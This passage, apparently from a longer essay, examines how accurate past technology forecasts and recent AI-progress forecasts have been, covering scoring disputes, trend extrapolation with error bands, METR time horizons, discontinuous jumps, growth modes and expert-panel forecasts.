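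Luu also criticised Karnofsky for leaving near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as wrong. Counting all 69 ambiguous predictions as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%. Luu's other complaint may matter more. Arb had marked as correct some statements that Luu would not have scored at all, such as the unfalsifiable claim that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

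Using a language model to score predictions has not removed the disagreement. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov and score them on Arb's scale. The model's scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found and were generally harsher on the other three.

### What a success rate leaves out

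In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser studied this record for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. This was partly because of vague wording and partly because forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

*The Year 2000* is unusual in giving enough hints to reconstruct a number. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates in their list. That might only mean that they thought most of the items deserved to be called likely. But they added a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser inferred that they gave each item in the main list more than 83%. If they gave each one 90% and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score was

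0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. From the same figures, Karnofsky draws the milder conclusion that past forecasters could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, but did not know how often they would be wrong.

A success rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can reach 100% by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser wanted to compare the old forecasts with a simple method applied to the same questions at the time, such as polling educated people or extending a straight line through past data. Almost nobody had made such a comparison, and he did not find Mullins's baseline of random guessing convincing.

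Some of the 81 military forecasts are nearly opposite to each other. One is that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another is that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. A second pair conflicts in the same way over electromagnetic guns. One forecast in each pair is likely to be right whatever happens. Another forecast, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force had acquired a stealthy one in the early 1990s.

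Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On those rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Heinlein's overall 32% therefore came almost entirely from easier predictions. The ratings are useful but not a true baseline, because the scorers made them decades later, knowing the outcomes.

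It is also hard to tell which methods work. In Mullins's data, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert judgment 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND report, so the gap might be due to the Delphi method, the questions RAND asked or their vague wording.

Finally, Muehlhauser questioned whether old forecasts resemble new ones. Few of the earlier forecasters expected anyone to check their work, and most wrote before research on calibration was widely known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran much better studies, with precise questions and fixed sets of answers that made a random guesser's score easy to calculate. But most questions in one project closed within six months, and the "long-term" results available from the other in 2005 mostly covered three to five years.

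Karnofsky thinks current forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the older forecasts. He argues that the science-fiction writers mostly made quick guesses, whereas recent forecasters have spent thousands of hours on their reports, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replied that these habits help only if the numbers come from knowledge of the subject. One model that Karnofsky relied on put the probability of AI transforming the world by 2100 at between 34% and 88%, depending largely on how much cheaper computation would become. Luu thought that input was made up. Effort probably helps somewhat, but the older record can't show how much, because so few of the forecasters in it made any effort.

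### Feasibility, dates and consequences

The post *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting social consequences or which products would sell.

Of Mullins's 423 forecast events, 56% happened and 36% happened on time. This gap doesn't show that feasibility is easier to forecast than timing, because every event that happened on time is also counted among those that happened. It is more informative that 64% of the events that happened did so within the permitted window. Whether forecasters were too optimistic about dates is harder to settle. Mullins found that they were as likely to be early as late, but that covers only events that had happened. If many of the 187 that had not are merely late, the forecasters were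 too optimistic.

The evidence on consequences is better. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The figures below are sums from Karnofsky's tables and leave out ambiguous cases.

| | Technical capability | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
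| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were more accurate about capability. One of Clarke's 1986 predictions, which Arb lists under technology and the economy, shows that a technology can exist without becoming widely used. He expected everyday passengers to "sail along at Mach 2" by 2019. Concorde was already carrying passengers at that speed when he wrote. The prediction failed because supersonic travel was too expensive for everyday passengers, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

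The forecasters may have been bolder about society than about technology, which would explain part of the gap. Not all social forecasts are difficult, either. In Mullins's study, population forecasts did best, with 41% succeeding, compared with 37% of technology forecasts and 19% of economic forecasts, which did worst. Population forecasters can rely on the fact that most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, but economic forecasters have no comparable fact to help them predict a country's income.

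These studies can't count the technologies that forecasters missed altogether. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the subjectivity of their judges. They consider a missed technology as serious an error as a wrong forecast, because a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. One reader of *Futurism's Track Record* gave home computers, the web and antibiotics as examples of missed technologies. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. He had, but he benefits from hindsight as Wells does, since nobody in 1946 could have known which of the many magazine stories to believe.

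### How few of the forecasts crossed a threshold

None of these studies classified its forecasts by whether they extended beyond a capability threshold, so there is no success rate for those that did. There cannot have been many, because seven in ten of Mullins's forecasts were not about technology, and Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their exclusion left out the atomic bomb, the clearest case of a weapon that changed what was possible in war.

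Computers and cheap communication arguably count as a technological threshold, since they changed how people work and live. If so, some forecasts across a threshold have succeeded. About 80% of the forecasts in those fields in *The Year 2000* came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright argues that forecasters could see where computing was heading because it had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967. These successful forecasts mostly predicted that the machines would arrive, and much less often what people would do with them.

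These studies scored no forecasts about what would happen after machines became more capable than people in general. Almost all the target dates fell before 2021, when no such machine existed, so scorers could check only predictions about the approach to that threshold. In 1986 Clarke wrote that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", and Arb gave him half marks. He also expected computers that program computers to come on the market and force thousands of programmers to retrain, which Arb marked wrong. GitHub began selling an AI program that writes code in 2022, three years after Clarke's date. Mullins's rule allows a 33-year forecast almost ten years of error, so under that rule at least the prediction that such computers would come on the market would have been right.

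A handful of such cases could not establish much even if all the scorers agreed. A forecaster with a 45% chance of being right each time would still get five in a row wrong about one time in twenty. The overall success rates do not show how accurate threshold forecasts are either. If ten of Mullins's 423 forecasts had concerned a threshold, the overall rate of 36% would be consistent with all ten failing or all ten succeeding, because the other 413 would have a success rate of 37% in the first case and 34% in the second. Applying the overall rate to forecasts about superhuman machines also assumes that these are about as hard as forecasts of city populations and fuel efficiency, which Vinge argued against.

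## Extrapolating a trend through a threshold

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. In Mullins's data, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert judgment, and in a 2022 tournament simple algorithms did about as well as the human forecasters. Extrapolation lets a forecaster predict an improvement without knowing how anyone will make it, as Vinge did when he dated the singularity from the growth of computer hardware. But it also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue unchanged, and a capability threshold is a likely place for that to change.

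### A line and its error band

The forecaster chooses a measure, such as the price per watt of solar panels, and plots it on a logarithmic scale, where a quantity that changes by the same percentage every year makes a straight line. Extending the line gives the forecast. Estimating how far the real price might stray from the forecast is harder.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this. If y_t is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, they assume that

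y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. After a shock, nothing pulls the cost back to its old line, so the forecaster should start from the latest cost and add the average yearly change over the past m years, once for each of the τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

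[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from only m past changes, since an error in the yearly rate is repeated in every year of the forecast. The fraction in front adjusts for estimating K from the same few years.

With five past changes (m = 5), the squared error one year ahead is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4K², so the typical error is about 1.5K. Twenty years ahead, the squared error is 2 × (20 + 80) = 200K², and the typical error is about 14K. Four fifths of that squared error comes from not knowing the rate. With 16 past changes, the typical error at twenty years falls to about 7K.

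Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they used the six most recent annual costs available at that point to forecast costs in every later year up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction. Once they corrected for this, the error bands fitted well. There was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast beyond 11 years.

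The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

They also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Continuing that trend gives about $0.27 for 2024. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for around $0.10 per watt, far below the central forecast but within the range that should contain 95% of outcomes.

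Manufacturers learn by making things, so a forecaster could extrapolate from the total number of units produced instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that forecasts from production were only slightly better. When one method missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction.

### Twenty months of AI time horizons

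The best-known trend in AI is in the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes a human two hours.

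Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. In March 2025 it stood at about one hour. A forecaster who extended the trend by 20 months would have expected

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate had held since March 2025, the result would have been

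1 hour × 2^(20/3.6) ≈ 47 hours.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 6.5 after 20 months and would differ by a factor of 42 after 40. The τ² term accounts for this growing gap. The reported 27 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about 4.2 months, if the old and new tasks measure the same thing.

A forecaster who distrusted the seven-month doubling time would still have had to choose another. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several, which vary with the models included in the trend line and the set of tasks they attempted. The last column uses each doubling time to extrapolate from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025.

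| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old; partly new gives the same | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | About 115 hours |

These figures show how much a forecast depends on the choice of record, though nobody could have used these exact ones in March 2025, because the lines include models released later that year. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test. For time horizons, the longest record gave a forecast three times too low, and the shortest, on the new tasks, gave one four times too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for that year at around 135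 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which would have implied a time horizon of 23 hours. That was close, but it was based on less than eight months of releases.

Restarting the trend from the latest measurement would have removed much of the error. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach about 17 hours a year later instead of 7. Cotra (2026) did a similar calculation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and got somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. A forecaster who believed in a fixed line would have expected progress to slow until it was back on the line.

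A realistic error band would also have helped. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Extending that relation to something that doubles every seven months gives K of about 0.9. With six years of past data, the error formula (without its leading fraction, since K here comes from other technologies) then gives one standard deviation as a factor of nearly four in either direction after 20 months, or a range of roughly 2 to 28 hours. The outcome was at the edge of that range, so it was not very surprising. However, the relation comes from the costs of chemicals and computer parts, none of which improved this fast.

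### When the measure runs out

The reported 27 hours came from new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. If a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do, so a trend can break near a threshold without any change in what the forecaster cares about. METR warned that its previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

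Adding harder tasks lets a test measure more capable models, but it also changes the estimates for models already tested. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. These revisions made progress since 2023 look faster. Long tasks are also hard to calibrate, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more.

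Some errors of this kind shift the trend without changing its slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given level 3.3 doublings later than the trend shows, which is 23 months at the old rate and 12 at the new one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even though a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious because they can change the slope. This could happen if, for example, METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

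Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could make progress up to 30 minutes look faster than it was, but it can't explain why horizons kept doubling quickly afterwards, when each doubling was harder.

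Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on the measure. This is right about claims such as "AI is now twice as capable". It is less damaging to a forecast that a model will complete a particular task by a particular date, because anyone can check whether it did.

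But someone forecasting a threshold usually wants to know about something other than test performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and warned that progress in other areas might not have. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks, at 80% reliability, with figures from inside AI companies. The projected horizons were 33 times those for OpenAI's own work and 41 times those for Google's.

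Even with a perfect forecast of the time horizon, we couldn't predict when the threshold would be crossed without specifying what horizon, on which tasks, would let a machine do a researcher's job.

### When a new process takes over

A trend can also break because people switch to a different method. For centuries ships set the record for crossing the Atlantic, and studying their speeds would not have led anyone to expect the first non-stop flight in 1919. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, collected cases like this and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one machine raised it by 300, the jump would be 150 years.

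*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step, and another five added between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the 1919 transatlantic flight added 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, and that the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, added about 500. A second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, added 1,335 years of progress in the speed of sending messages.

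AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* proposes using the frequency of discontinuous jumps in past trends as a starting estimate for AI, to be revised with more specific evidence. It found ten jumps in 37 trends, but the project deliberately looked for jumps, so its sample probably contains more of them than a random one would. The trends also cover long periods. If they averaged a century each, ten jumps would mean a chance of about 2.7% per trend per decade.

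Some jumps were also easier to foresee than their size would suggest. In 1919, aeroplanes moved the record for Atlantic crossings forward by the equivalent of 351 years of progress. They had been improving since 1903, but none of that progress appeared in the record until their range was long enough to cross the ocean. A forecaster who had followed their range could have seen the jump coming. This would not have worked for nuclear weapons, because there were no earlier, weaker nuclear bombs to follow.

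### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 exchange with Vinge, looked for changes of process in the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
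|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | — |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a fourth mode brought a speed-up in the same range, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each earlier mode before the next took over. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century. This method extrapolates from the changes between growth modes instead of from growth within one mode. It is one of the few methods that give a number for the period after a threshold without otherwise describing that period.

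The forecast is sensitive to the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson's fitted curve was approaching, which the world economy has never sustained. Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years. With that figure, the industrial economy grew only 39 times as fast as the farming economy, and the forecast for the next doubling time becomes anything from five weeks to seven months.

The more basic objection is that the inference rests on two transitions. If the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a normal distribution, the standard 95% prediction interval from two observations runs from a halving of the growth rate to a 68,000-fold increase. Hanson also considered an earlier growth mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The human hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. Counting the shift from brain growth to hunting as a third transition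 narrows the interval to between a 40-fold and a 760-fold increase, but only by treating animal brain size and human economic output as one series.

Hanson's division of economic history into growth modes is a choice, because estimates of ancient output are mostly guesses about population, and a smoothly accelerating curve may fit them about as well. His pattern is a reason not to assume that the growth rates of the past century are permanent, but it is a very poor guide to the size or date of the next change.

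### When a technology speeds up its own development

Good's intelligence explosion would break a trend in another way, because the machines would do the research that improves them. If the first doubling of some ability took seven months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 7/(1 − 0.8) = 35 months. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before that date.

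In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a trend would fail early. He recalls a model from a 1960 paper under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper, and on that day there were a little over eight billion people.

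Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He holds that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs; by the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Bottlenecks also slow progress. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms set physical limits. Finally, performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

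This last argument depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad's evidence includes chess, where exponentially more computing power brought only a steady rise in Elo rating. But every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so those odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily.

The best reply to the argument about ideas is that progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability makes research r times faster, and that the next doubling needs c times as much work. The next doubling will then take c/r times as long. Thorstad is surely right that c is greater than 1, but progress speeds up whenever r is greater than c. He cites a finding that keeping chips on their two-year doubling schedule took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over about 21 doublings, that works out to about 14% more work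 for each one. If AI were like chips in this respect, doublings would get shorter if each one sped up research by more than about 14%. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already allow for diminishing returns.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some evidence about r. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from going further. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of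 the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubled pace shows that the feedback has begun, which makes the claim less extraordinary than it was when Thorstad wrote. The feedback may still not outpace the growing difficulty of further progress for many more doublings, and his case against sustained hyperbolic growth remains strong. But crossing a threshold may not require sustained growth. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even his bottleneck example allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

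A forecaster therefore most needs to know where the curve will bend. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve well before any singularity, but say that nobody knows at what point this will happen for AI research. Past data are little help because growth far below a ceiling barely differs from growth without one. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, growth at 1% of the ceiling is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. Data up to today would therefore look almost the same whether the ceiling was a hundred or a thousand times above today's level.

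## How forecasts of AI progress made since 2021 turned out

Forecasts of AI progress made since 2021 are easier to check than those of the 1960s futurists, because they usually answered clearly worded questions with fixed dates, and many gave probabilities. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events, and most of the forecasts underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

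### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on various risks to humanity (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the near future accurately tended to hold particular views about the distant future.

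The 169 participants were asked 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the questions concerned AI tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
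| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These numbers may be better compared with 50% than with 100%. Suppose each is the chance that the group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many questions, because outcomes would land in the upper half of the expected range as often as in the lower half. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But these four questions are closely related, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who didn't expect that improvement was likely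 to miss all four, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. This may be one reason the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

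Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A set of questions like that rewards people for expecting continuity and penalizes them little for missing a rare large change, which is what a threshold forecaster is trying to predict.

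The organisers also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. People who thought AI might well destroy humanity were about as accurate as those who thought the idea absurd. Short-run skill may have no bearing on judgements about long-run risk, or 38 questions may be too few to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Either way, the results give no reason to put more weight on the more accurate forecasters' estimates for 2100.

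### An expert panel overtaken within months

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. It has 60 superforecasters and over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) acknowledged that most of the panel's forecasts were far less dramatic than what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

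In October 2026, panel member Benjamin Todd scored forecasts by the panel, himself and others in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He starts with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 Todd forecast that the best model would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

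A forecast about programming failed even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each of the four previous leaders had solved one. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so a few lucky solutions can be mistaken for years of progress. But Todd gives an even higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems.

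Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion may have been too high.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. That is a generous reading, because 18 months is three times as long as they predicted.

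The panel has revised its long-range views upwards, though not by much. It rates the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A small revision could be reasonable, because it is hard to predict from test scores how widely people will use a technology. The panel's short-range forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. In the spring survey, its median forecasts for METR's time horizon (at 80% success) at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by the time the survey closed in May.

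### The mathematics that AI was to do in 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. It was the fourth in a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains its methods. Todd reports that the median estimate for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054.

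In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed, or "blow up", under the standard equations for a moving fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

Dates from surveys of this kind deserve some suspicion even before events overtake them, because wording can shift them so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median date for machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The two descriptions aren't identical, but a 69-year gap between them is hard to believe. The question about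 mathematics left less room for interpretation, and the median was still 28 years out.

AI models solved several mathematical problems in quick succession, which makes it harder to dismiss any one of them as a fluke. Fortune (2026) traces the sequence from the middle of 2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry. In July, an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October.

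The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had considered the Millennium problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, with 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Those who gave low numbers often cited the base rate: mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since the prize began. One problem in 25 years is about 4% a year, which works out to

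9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

For the first two dates, the median forecast almost exactly matched one that assumed mathematicians would keep solving these problems at the old rate, with AI's help each time. It allowed for almost no increase in that rate from AI.

A 10% forecast is not refuted when the event happens. The experts also disagreed more than the median suggests, and a quarter of them thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%. Some of the low forecasts were partly due to the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award.

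In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus collectively gave AI a 38% chance. That forecast was closer to the outcome, though the question was easier because it did not require forecasters to predict a date. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 people. That question would be harder to grade because the AI must work alone. The solution followed a strategy close to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper describes it as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, as the European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out two days after the announcement. The panel's wording, "solve or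 substantially assist", covers the result whether or not the AI is judged to have worked alone.

Mathematics is especially relevant here. Most AI tests measure whether a machine can do what some people can already do, but a proof that no mathematician had managed to find goes beyond that. Forecasts of such a proof are the closest these records come to forecasts across a capability threshold, and they were among the worst.

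### Forecasts that were close, and one that was too fast

A less well-known group did much better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a forecasting survey by AI Digest, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not representative of the public. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

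| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
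| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

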